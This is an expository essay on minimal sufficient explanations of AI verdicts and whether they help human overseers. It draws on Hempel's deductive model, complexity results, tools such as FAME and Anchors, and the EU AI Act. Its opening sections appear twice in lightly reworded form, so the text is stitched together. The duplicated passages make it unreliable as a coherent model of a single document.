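# Are minimal sufficient explanations what human overseers of AI need?

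## What a minimal sufficient explanation is and what an overseer has to do

A minimal sufficient explanation shows why an AI system gave a particular output, here called the verdict, by listing facts about the case that together guarantee it. No fact on the list can be removed without losing the guarantee. Researchers in formal explainable AI, who use logic and automated reasoning to analyse trained models, have worked on such explanations since about 2018. They also call them sufficient reasons, abductive explanations or prime-implicant explanations. Over the same period, laws and ethical guidelines have come to require that a person, the overseer, take responsibility for many AI systems and accept, override, correct or audit what they do. A computer can prove that an explanation is sufficient and minimal, but it is much less settled whether having one helps an overseer do the job better.

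Suppose a university sorts applications with an AI system far simpler than a real one. The system uses three facts about each applicant: whether they passed the entrance exam, have good school grades, and have work experience. It recommends admitting anyone who passed the exam and also has good grades, work experience, or both. One applicant passed the exam and has good grades but no work experience. The system recommends admission, and an admissions officer has to sign the letter.

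"Because the applicant passed the exam and has good grades" is a minimal sufficient explanation of the system's recommendation to admit. Given those two facts, the system would recommend admission with or without work experience. Neither fact is enough alone, because the system rejects everyone who failed the exam, as well as those who passed but have poor grades and no work experience.

### Explanation as deduction

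The idea that to explain something is to derive it is much older than AI. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the classic statement of this idea, which philosophers now call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). The paper's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment, then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside the tube; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Some premises of this explanation are particular conditions, such as the tube being glass and partly full of mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

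Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a sound explanation:

- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must actually need them.
- The premises must have content that observation or experiment could test, at least in principle.
- The premises must be true.

They considered weakening the last requirement so that an explanation would need only strong support from the available evidence, but rejected this. It would mean that an explanation refuted by later evidence had been correct until then, whereas we normally conclude that it was never correct.

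A deduction answers a why-question by showing that the event "was to be expected" given the circumstances and the laws, according to a later work by Hempel quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Hempel and Oppenheim inferred that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the outcome. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless we could have used its premises to predict the event, had we known them in time. By this test, a tyre that blew out at high speed is not enough to explain a car accident, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

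In well-known counterexamples, a deduction meets every requirement of the model but explains nothing, because a premise is irrelevant or the reasoning runs from effect to cause. The model also leaves open what a law is. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Even if the second is true, it does not explain why any one member is bald. Philosophers have not agreed on what makes only the first a law.

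### The same pattern in an AI system

The admission case fits the deductive-nomological model if the system's decision rule serves as the law and the applicant's data serve as the conditions. The system recommends admission for anyone who passed the exam and has good grades. This applicant meets both conditions, so the system recommends admission. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) explicitly treats the trained model as the counterpart of a law. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue more broadly that the deductive-nomological model applies to neural networks just as it would to any other scientific phenomenon.

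A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same input, so its decision rule has no exceptions within its domain. In that respect the rule does better than most laws outside physics. Like the gas law, and unlike the generalization about the bald school board, it also covers cases that never occurred. It applies to people who never applied, which we need in order to claim that the system *would* have admitted someone.

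*Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022), however, concludes that a neural network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation, because a full deductive-nomological explanation draws its law from a theory, while a network learns its rule statistically from examples and labels. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "why?" is ambiguous. If the officer wants to know why the system recommended admission, the rule answers the question, wherever it came from. If the officer wants to know why this applicant is likely to do well at university, the rule is only a pattern in old data, and validly deducing the prediction from it doesn't make the prediction more credible. A minimal sufficient explanation answers the first question, but an officer about to sign the letter probably cares about the second as well.

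The formal version of the ideal takes only a few symbols. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, describe a classifier as a function κ that assigns a class to every point in a feature space 𝔽, meaning every possible combination of feature values. Let *v* be the case at hand and *c* = κ(*v*) its verdict. A set of features *X* is sufficient when:

for every *x* in 𝔽, if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *X*, then κ(*x*) = *c*

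A set of features *X* is sufficient if the verdict stays the same whenever the features in *X* keep their actual values, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. To check this, we only need to try removing features one at a time. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, some set with just one feature removed would be too. Most algorithms for finding these explanations rely on this shortcut.

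A premise here is a feature together with its value, such as "grades: good". In other settings it may be a rule, a consideration or a whole sentence. The admissions system has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible applications. If the exam and the grades are both fixed, two applications remain, and the system admits both. If only the exam is fixed, four remain, and the system refuses one of them. If only the grades are fixed, four remain, and the system refuses two.

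Hempel and Oppenheim did not require explanations to be minimal. They required the deduction to need its laws but not its particular conditions, so a derivation that also mentioned the applicant's eye colour would pass. Erasmus and colleagues point out that we can replace one law with a long list of laws that jointly entail it, and the result is still an explanation, only harder to understand. On that view, a record of every multiplication inside a neural network would explain its output. Erasmus and colleagues reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand more easily. Cutting superfluous premises is a natural way to attempt this.

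### The case for the ideal

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that the answer to a "why" question about a prediction should be an "irreducible subset of the features" that is sufficient for the prediction. Their main reason is that such a subset guarantees the prediction. Well-known explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP treat the model as a closed box, try it on altered inputs, and give each feature a score for its contribution. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that these methods offer no guarantee of rigour. Suppose the officer's screen showed 0.5 for grades, 0.4 for the exam and 0.1 for the lack of work experience. The officer could not conclude from these scores that the system would admit the next applicant with the same grades and exam result, but could conclude it with certainty from the sufficient set.

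Switching to a model that people can read would not guarantee the university minimal explanations. The usual suggestion is a decision tree, which asks one question after another until it reaches a verdict, with the path through the tree serving as the explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev resist this proposal most, because a path can include superfluous items. Suppose the admissions system is a tree whose first question is about work experience, and an applicant's path is: no work experience, passed the exam, good grades, admit. The first item is superfluous, and an officer reading the path could easily conclude that having no work experience had counted in the applicant's favour. In a published tree for tic-tac-toe with five features, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show a case where two features suffice for the verdict. In principle, a path can contain any number of superfluous items, and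 in their experiments on decision trees and ordered lists of if-then rules, explanations read directly from the model often contained many. They doubt that people could usually remove these items by eye, so they want software to do it.

The guarantee also makes the explanation easy to test, because it amounts to a rule that the system admits every applicant who passed the exam and has good grades. One such applicant whom the system refused would disprove the rule. An auditor can search the records for one, or submit a fictitious application that meets both conditions. It is hard to think of a comparable test for the claim that grades contributed 0.5.

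I think these arguments are strong as far as they go.

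## What a minimal sufficient explanation is and what an overseer has to do

A minimal sufficient explanation is one way to explain why an AI system gave a particular output, or verdict. It consists of facts about the case that together guarantee the verdict, and it leaves out every fact the guarantee doesn't need. Researchers in formal explainable AI, who use logic and automated reasoning to analyse trained models, have worked on such explanations since about 2018. They also call them sufficient reasons, abductive explanations or prime-implicant explanations. Over the same period, laws and ethical guidelines have come to require a human overseer for many AI systems, someone who accepts, overrides, corrects or audits what they do. A computer can prove that an explanation is sufficient and minimal, but whether having it helps an overseer do the job better is much less settled.

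In an invented example, far simpler than a real system, a university uses an AI system to sort applications. The system uses three facts about each applicant: whether they passed the entrance exam, have good school grades, and have work experience. It recommends admission for anyone who passed the exam and also has good grades, work experience or both. One applicant passed the exam and has good grades but no work experience. The system recommends admission, and an admissions officer has to sign the letter.

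"The applicant passed the exam and has good grades" is a minimal sufficient explanation of the system's recommendation to admit. It is sufficient because, given those two facts, the system would recommend admission with or without work experience. It is minimal because neither fact is enough alone. The system rejects everyone who failed the exam, and it rejects people who passed but have poor grades and no work experience.

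### Explanation as deduction

The idea that explaining something means deriving it is much older than AI. Its classic statement is in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), and philosophers now call it the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"). The paper's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment, then rises quickly. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside the tube. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Some premises of the explanation are particular conditions, such as the fact that the tube is glass and partly full of mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

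Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a sound explanation:

- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must actually need them.
- The premises must have content that observation or experiment could test, at least in principle.
- The premises must be true.

They considered weakening the last requirement so that an explanation would need only strong support from the available evidence, but rejected the idea. Under the weaker version, a well-supported explanation would be correct until later evidence refuted it, whereas people normally conclude that a refuted explanation was never correct.

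Hempel later wrote that a deduction explains an event by showing that it "was to be expected" given the circumstances and the laws (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*). He and Oppenheim had already concluded from the same idea that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the outcome is already known. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. By this test, a tyre blowing out at high speed does not fully explain a car accident, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

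In well-known counterexamples to the model, a deduction meets every requirement but explains nothing, because a premise is irrelevant or because the reasoning runs from effect to cause. The model also leaves open what a law is. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Even if the claim about the board is true, it does not explain why any one member is bald. Philosophers have not agreed on what separates a law from a generalization that is only accidentally true.

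### The same pattern in an AI system

The admission case fits the deductive-nomological model if the system's decision rule takes the place of the law and the applicant's data take the place of the conditions. The system recommends admitting anyone who passed the exam and has good grades; this applicant meets both conditions, so the system recommends admission. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) explicitly treats the trained model as the counterpart of a law. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue more broadly that the deductive-nomological model applies to neural networks just as it does to any other scientific phenomenon.

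A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same input, so its decision rule has no exceptions within its own domain, unlike most generalisations in biology or economics. The rule is also more like the gas law than the bald school board in that it covers people who never applied, which matters for any claim that the system *would* have admitted someone.

*Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) raises the objection that a neural network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation, because a full deductive-nomological explanation draws its law from a theory, while a network learns its rule statistically from labelled examples. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "why?" can mean two things here. If the officer wants to know why the system recommended admission, the rule answers the question, regardless of where the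 rule came from. If the officer wants to know why this applicant is likely to do well at university, the rule is only a pattern in old data, and validly deducing the prediction from it makes the prediction no more credible. A minimal sufficient explanation answers the question about the system, but an officer about to sign the letter probably cares about the applicant as well.

The formal version of the ideal takes only a few symbols. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, describe a classifier as a function κ that assigns a class to every point in a feature space 𝔽, meaning every possible combination of feature values. Let *v* be the case at hand and *c* = κ(*v*) its verdict. A set of features *X* is sufficient when:

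for every *x* in 𝔽, if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *X*, then κ(*x*) = *c*

A set of features *X* is sufficient if the verdict never changes when the features in *X* keep their actual values and all the others vary. It is minimal if removing any feature means it is no longer sufficient. To check this, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, some set with only one feature removed would be too. Most algorithms for finding these explanations rely on this shortcut.

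A premise here is a feature together with its value, such as "grades: good". In other settings it may be a rule, a consideration or a whole sentence. The admissions system's three yes-or-no features allow eight applications. Fixing the exam and the grades leaves two applications, both of which the system admits. Fixing only the exam leaves four, one of which it refuses. Fixing only the grades also leaves four, two of which it refuses.

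Hempel and Oppenheim did not require explanations to be minimal. They required the laws to be necessary for the deduction, but not the particular conditions, so a derivation that also mentioned the applicant's eye colour would still count as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues point out that if one replaces a law with a long list of laws that jointly entail it, the result is still an explanation, only harder to understand. On that view, a record of every multiplication inside a neural network would explain its output. Erasmus and colleagues reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand more easily. Cutting superfluous premises is a natural way to attempt this.

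### The case for the ideal

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that a "why" question about a prediction should be answered with an "irreducible subset of the features" that is sufficient for it, mainly because such a subset guarantees the prediction. Well-known tools such as LIME and SHAP treat the model as a closed box, try it on altered inputs, and give each feature a score for its contribution. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that such methods offer no guarantee of rigour. Suppose the officer's screen showed 0.5 for grades, 0.4 for the exam and 0.1 for the lack of work experience. The officer could not infer anything from these scores about the next applicant with the same grades and exam result, but could be certain from the sufficient set that the system will admit that applicant too.

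A decision tree reaches a verdict through a series of questions, and the path through them can include answers that aren't needed to explain the verdict. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev most want to resist the proposal that the university use a model people can read, usually a decision tree, and treat the path as the explanation. Suppose the tree's first question is about work experience, and an applicant's path is "no work experience, passed the exam, good grades, admit". The first item is superfluous. Worse, an officer reading the path could easily conclude that having no work experience had counted in the applicant's favour.

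Published decision trees have the same defect. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show a case from a tic-tac-toe tree where the path uses five features but two suffice for the verdict. In principle, a path can contain any number of unnecessary features. In their experiments on decision trees and ordered lists of if-then rules, explanations read directly from the model often contained many of them. They doubt that people could usually remove them by eye, so they want software to do it.

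The guarantee also makes the explanation easy to test, because it amounts to a rule that the system admits any applicant who passed the exam and has good grades. A single refusal of such an applicant would disprove the rule. An auditor can search the records for one or submit a made-up application. It is hard to think of an equally simple test for the claim that grades contributed 0.5.

These arguments are strong, but they concern only the explanation, not the person reading it. The experiments measured redundancy, and removing redundancy from an explanation does not necessarily improve anyone's decisions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also assume that a human decision maker generally has no interest in the model's internal details. That is plausible for an officer with one letter to sign, but much less so for someone trying to find out what is wrong with the system.

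### Four jobs

Overseers have at least four tasks: accepting or overriding the system's individual verdicts, predicting what it will do in other cases, looking for faults and biases in it, and telling affected people what decided their case. An explanation can help a lot with one of these tasks and be nearly useless for another.

Most people picture an overseer's job as accepting or overriding the system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, calls this real-time oversight and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. The most demanding standard for it is appropriate reliance, which means stepping in when the system is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. The minimal explanation shows the admissions officer which two facts are worth verifying, because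 its guarantee no longer holds if, say, someone entered the exam result wrongly. But the officer still has to judge whether an exam pass and good grades are adequate grounds for admission, and that takes knowledge the explanation doesn't provide.

An overseer who can predict where a system will go wrong can spend time there. The officer's explanation gives a perfect prediction for two of the eight possible applications and none for the other six. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that show how much this matters in practice. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using their understanding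 of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. They also wanted an interface that gave them insight into its capabilities and decision process. The workshops involved four small groups describing their own experience, so they don't prove that such insight catches more errors. They do suggest that overseers with many cases to check want to know about the system more than about each verdict.

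Finding faults requires an even wider view. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and give the example of a designer who watches for a model's performance to drift over many cases. Overseers can often judge fairness between groups only in aggregate, too. The explanation of the successful application leaves out work experience, which decides the outcome for everyone who passed the exam with poor grades. An auditor might well question a rule that favours people who have already had a job, but nothing in this one explanation would prompt them to do so.

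Suppose the next applicant also passed the exam but has poor grades and no work experience, and the system recommends refusal. The minimal sufficient explanation is "poor grades and no work experience", because with those two facts the system would recommend refusal even if the applicant had passed the exam. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some people affected by such decisions a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that rest on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The two facts could reasonably count as the main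 elements, but they don't explain the system's role. That would include whether the officer checked anything before signing, which is not a feature of the application and so cannot appear in any set of its features.

### What effective oversight requires

A good explanation is only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four conditions from it. The overseer must be able to make a difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in charge of their own actions (self-control) and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). They also discuss an AI tool that assesses university applications, and suggest that the overseer might have enough causal power there if they can disregard the recommendation and report problems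 to the provider. Explanations bear on epistemic access. An overseer can be ignorant of a good deal and still meet that condition, as long as they know which risk is imminent and what would avert it. The other conditions can fail however good the explanation is. For example, an overseer lacks self-control in the relevant sense if watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

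Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. They compare monitoring to detecting a signal in noise. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An explanation can provide some of that information, as can system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts, but even a flawless explanation doesn't help an officer who never opens it. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at the time. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They are also sceptical about explainability, which they think does not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

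European law requires less of explanations than one might expect. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers:

- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
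- to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- to interpret the output correctly
- to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- to intervene or stop the system safely

The article does not require an explanation of each verdict. It comes closest in the point on interpreting outputs, which mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available". A minimal sufficient explanation could be such a tool, but so could a feature score or a confidence figure. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the point on automation bias, arguing that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

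Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. For now, developers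 have to work out for themselves what an overseer's screen should show.

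## Producing a minimal sufficient explanation

Software usually finds a minimal sufficient explanation by starting with every fact about the case and deleting those that aren't needed for the guarantee. This takes few steps, but for a neural network each step can be a very hard problem, so many researchers settle for something weaker.

### Deleting one feature at a time

The goal is a set *S* of features of the case *x* that guarantees the verdict and contains nothing superfluous. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the idea with a college admissions system that has four yes-or-no features: good grades (G), a pass in the entrance exam (E), being male (M) and coming from a rich home town (R). The system admits an applicant when

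G and (E or M or R)

Lisa has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich home town, so the system admits her. All four facts together obviously guarantee that verdict. The deletion algorithm tests whether it can do without each of them in turn:

1. **Sex.** Two possible applicants share Lisa's grades, exam result and home town, and the system admits both. The algorithm drops her sex.
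2. **Home town.** Four possible applicants share her grades and exam result. The system admits all four, so the home town goes too.
3. **Exam.** Eight possible applicants share her grades. The system refuses one of them, who failed the exam, is not male and does not come from a rich home town. The exam stays.
4. **Grades.** Eight possible applicants share her exam result, and the system refuses the four with poor grades. The grades stay.

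The result is {G, E}, meaning the system admits Lisa because she has good grades and passed the exam. One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that can't be removed from the set still can't be removed after the set shrinks.

Testing the exam before the home town would have produced a different minimal set. The algorithm deletes features one by one because Lisa's exam result and home town are each dispensable as long as the other stays, but dropping both would destroy the guarantee. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the algorithm therefore can't save time by testing all the features separately and then deleting every one that passed.

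### How hard the problem is

The algorithm needs only one sufficiency check per feature, but a check can be a lot of work. For Lisa, going through every possible applicant in all four steps means looking up 22 verdicts. With thirty yes-or-no features, a single check near the end could cover more than 500 million possible applicants.

Some models allow a shortcut. In a decision tree, the software follows Lisa's answer at each question about a feature in the set and takes both branches at every other question. If all the endpoints it reaches give the same verdict, the set is sufficient. According to Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Neural networks have no such convenient structure. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through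 the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard the tasks are in the worst case for models with yes-or-no features:

| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time roughly means manageable. When a sufficiency check is coNP-complete, one counterexample is enough to show that a set is not sufficient, but nobody knows a method that can always confirm quickly that there are no counterexamples. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. Even if a machine could answer every sufficiency check instantly, finding the smallest set would be difficult. All this assumes that P and NP differ, along with similar conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

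A smallest set is harder to find than a minimal one because the deletion algorithm stops at the first set it cannot shrink, even if a smaller sufficient set exists. In an example by Boumazouza and colleagues, features 2 and 3 together guarantee a verdict but neither is enough alone, so {2, 3} is minimal. Feature 1 is also sufficient by itself, but an algorithm that deletes it early will miss this smaller set. In the worst case, finding a smallest set requires considering all 2ⁿ subsets of *n* features.

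The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hitting-set optimisation, the usual way to avoid most of that work. Every counterexample differs from the actual case in certain features, and a sufficient set must include at least one of them. The software collects these lists of features, finds the smallest set that includes something from each, and checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the check produces a new counterexample, and the software adds its list and searches again.

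### Explanations for neural networks

For neural networks, researchers usually shrink the range of cases that the guarantee covers. They no longer let the other features take any value at all, but only values within a small distance ε of the actual ones. Writing κ for the classifier as before, *S* is sufficient within that range when:

for every *z* with |*zᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for all *i*, if *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* for all *i* in *S*, then κ(*z*) = κ(*x*)

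Programs that verify neural networks can answer this kind of question, at least for fairly small networks. Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method with VERIX+, the leading earlier one, on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. For one digit network, VERIX+ found minimal sets of 280 pixels in 14 seconds on average. Combining the two methods took about as long and produced minimal sets averaging 224 pixels. Both results are minimal, so the 56-pixel gap gives some idea of how much larger a minimal set can be than a smallest one.

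Their method, FAME, gets around the restriction on deleting features in bulk. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could push the network towards a different verdict. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the current margin, FAME can safely delete the group. The limits are conservative, so some unnecessary pixels may remain, and an exact solver can look for them afterwards. For one traffic sign network, the first stage took 7 seconds and left an average of 322 pixels, while VERIX+ took 185 seconds and left 338. Continuing with the exact solver took about two more minutes and did not reduce FAME's average. On another traffic sign network, however, VERIX+ found somewhat smaller sets than FAME.

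An overseer could view 322 pixels as a shaded area on the image, but the proof only guarantees that faint noise outside that area cannot change the classification. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker. In these experiments, the noise limit ε was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, which is 5% and 1% of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does.

The search is much easier with a more convenient kind of network, such as a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use the small networks to work out how far each feature could move the total towards the opposite verdict. They rank the features this way to decide which to hold fixed first, and a short search along the ranking then finds a smallest sufficient set.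 On breast cancer data, these sets averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds to find, while ordinary deletion in a fixed order took 635 seconds and left about 17. On one of two credit datasets, the new method was slower than ordinary deletion (318 seconds against 146), but its explanations were still much shorter.

Most networks are not additive. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that most methods for neural networks still aim for minimal sets rather than the smallest ones, typically by removing a feature and checking whether the remaining ones are still sufficient. The algorithm did essentially the same for Lisa.

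### Settling for a high probability

A strict guarantee can require a much longer explanation than seems reasonable. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a system with 1,000 yes-or-no features, where the first is worth 1,000 points and each of the others is worth 1. A positive verdict requires at least 1,250 points. If an input has all the features, every minimal sufficient explanation consists of the first feature and 250 of the others. But if only the first feature is fixed and a coin toss decides each of the others, they will add about 500 points, and the verdict will be positive with a probability of at least 0.999999.

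A natural relaxation is to require only that the verdict stay the same with some chosen probability δ when the remaining features vary at random:

Pr[κ(*z*) = κ(*x*), given that *z* agrees with *x* on *S*] ≥ δ

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate this with an invented loan application. A strict explanation of the approval might need six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. Income and debt-to-income ratio might be enough if the overseer accepts that 2% of applicants who match on those two would get a different decision.

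In Lisa's case, good grades alone are enough for δ = 0.875, because the system admits seven of the eight possible kinds of applicant with good grades. The exception is a woman who failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich home town. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know about her, but the shorter explanation leaves her out. The 0.875 figure is correct only if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If most real applicants with good grades were women from poorer towns who had failed the exam, the true figure would be much lower.

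The relaxation can make explanations harder to compute. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features in which the verdict is positive unless exactly two features are present. For an input with all three features and δ set to 5/8, fixing nothing meets the threshold, because five of the eight possible inputs get a positive verdict. But deleting any single feature from the full set lowers the probability to 1/2, so the deletion algorithm would return all three features, when the correct answer is to fix none. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal explanations of this kind even for decision trees, where minimal explanations with a strict guarantee are easy to find.

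In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show that for individual verdicts by neural networks and large collections of trees, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any fixed multiple of the smallest size, again unless P equals NP. Their results are much better for sets of features that settle the verdict with high probability on average over a whole dataset. Adding a feature can never lower that average, so deletion works again, and it runs in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. Such a set would help an auditor who wants to know which features the system mostly relies on, but it wouldn't explain why the system admitted Lisa.

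For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method that works if the user accepts a probability very close to δ. They argue that a bank customer who asked for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997%. A bank that had promised 95% might object to the shortfall, but it could set the target slightly higher.

Many tools only estimate the probability. Anchors, a 2018 tool that researchers have also tested with users, alters the case at random and looks for a set of features that nearly always preserves the verdict. Darwiche and Hirth regard its results as approximations of sufficient reasons. An approximation can be pessimistic, including something superfluous, or optimistic, leaving out something the guarantee needs, as "good grades" does for Lisa.

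Sampling is quick but can miss rare exceptions. Bassan and colleagues tested this on their additive models by replacing each formal check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the two credit datasets, this cut the time per explanation from minutes to 5 to 7 seconds. The explanations also became shorter, but a verifier could confirm that only 31% of them were sufficient on one dataset and 25% on the other. An overseer reading the explanations could not have told which ones were sufficient.

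### Networks that produce their own explanations

Searching for an explanation after the network has made a prediction is slow, so in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train the network to produce one itself. Along with its prediction, the network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input a second time, with those features unchanged and the others altered. Training penalises wrong predictions, predictions that change on the second pass, and high scores. The penalty on high scores keeps the explanations short.

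On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the trained network's explanations covered an average of 0.46% of the image and took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce. Anchors' explanations covered 20% and took two minutes. But the trained network's explanations remained sufficient in only 81% of cases, compared with 89% for Anchors. These figures don't prove sufficiency, because the test tried to change the verdict by slightly altering the other pixels, and a different attack might succeed where this one failed.

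In a text task where the network judged how two sentences relate, its explanations remained sufficient 96% of the time when a neutral mask replaced all the other words, compared with 49% for explanations from SIS, an existing search method. However, the network's explanations contained 39% of the words, and those from SIS only 13%. When random words replaced the others, the network's explanations had to include about half the text, which saves the reader little.

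A university could not use this method on an admissions system it already had. It would have to train a new one, which might be slightly less accurate. In tests, accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet and by less than 1% on the text tasks, but rose slightly on handwritten digits.

### Inputs that could never occur

In experiments on handwritten digits, the size and sufficiency of explanations depended heavily on what happened to the pixels outside them. When Bassan and colleagues trained the network with random values for the other pixels, the explanations covered 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels. When they turned the other pixels black, the explanations covered 24%. Anchors' explanations of the same digits remained sufficient 98% of the time against small deliberate changes to the other pixels, but only 16% of the time when those pixels were turned black.

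Most of these altered images look nothing like a handwritten digit, and a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data can be arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose developers train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its verdicts by replacing the word with a mask symbol. That symbol wasn't in the training data for this task, so the model's response to it depends largely on the model's starting point and on random choices made before training. The explanation compares the model's response to the word with its response to the symbol. A user would expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned about the word, but it also partly reflects the starting point and those random choices.

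Strict guarantees can also lengthen an explanation by covering cases that cannot occur. Suppose an admissions system uses age and years of work experience. A check over every combination of values includes an 18-year-old with twenty years of experience. If the system rejects that impossible applicant, the explanation may need an extra premise just to exclude them. Software can avoid this if it is given the dependencies between features. But someone may well enter the wrong age on a form, and an auditor might want to know how the system would respond.

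Hase and colleagues suggest making the altered inputs familiar to the model by adding a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of the words removed. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing words. They acknowledge that it doesn't remove every accidental influence, and it requires retraining the model. They also compared several ways of searching for good explanations, including Anchors, using the same amount of computation for each. Only one of these, a method of their own, consistently did better than random search.

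### Weighing advantages against losses

Many decisions come from adding up considerations that favor different options. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues adapt minimal sufficient explanations to such decisions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it usually estimates one total for each action. Their system instead estimates each kind of reward separately, such as fuel saved or crashes avoided. The software can then compare two actions on each kind of reward.

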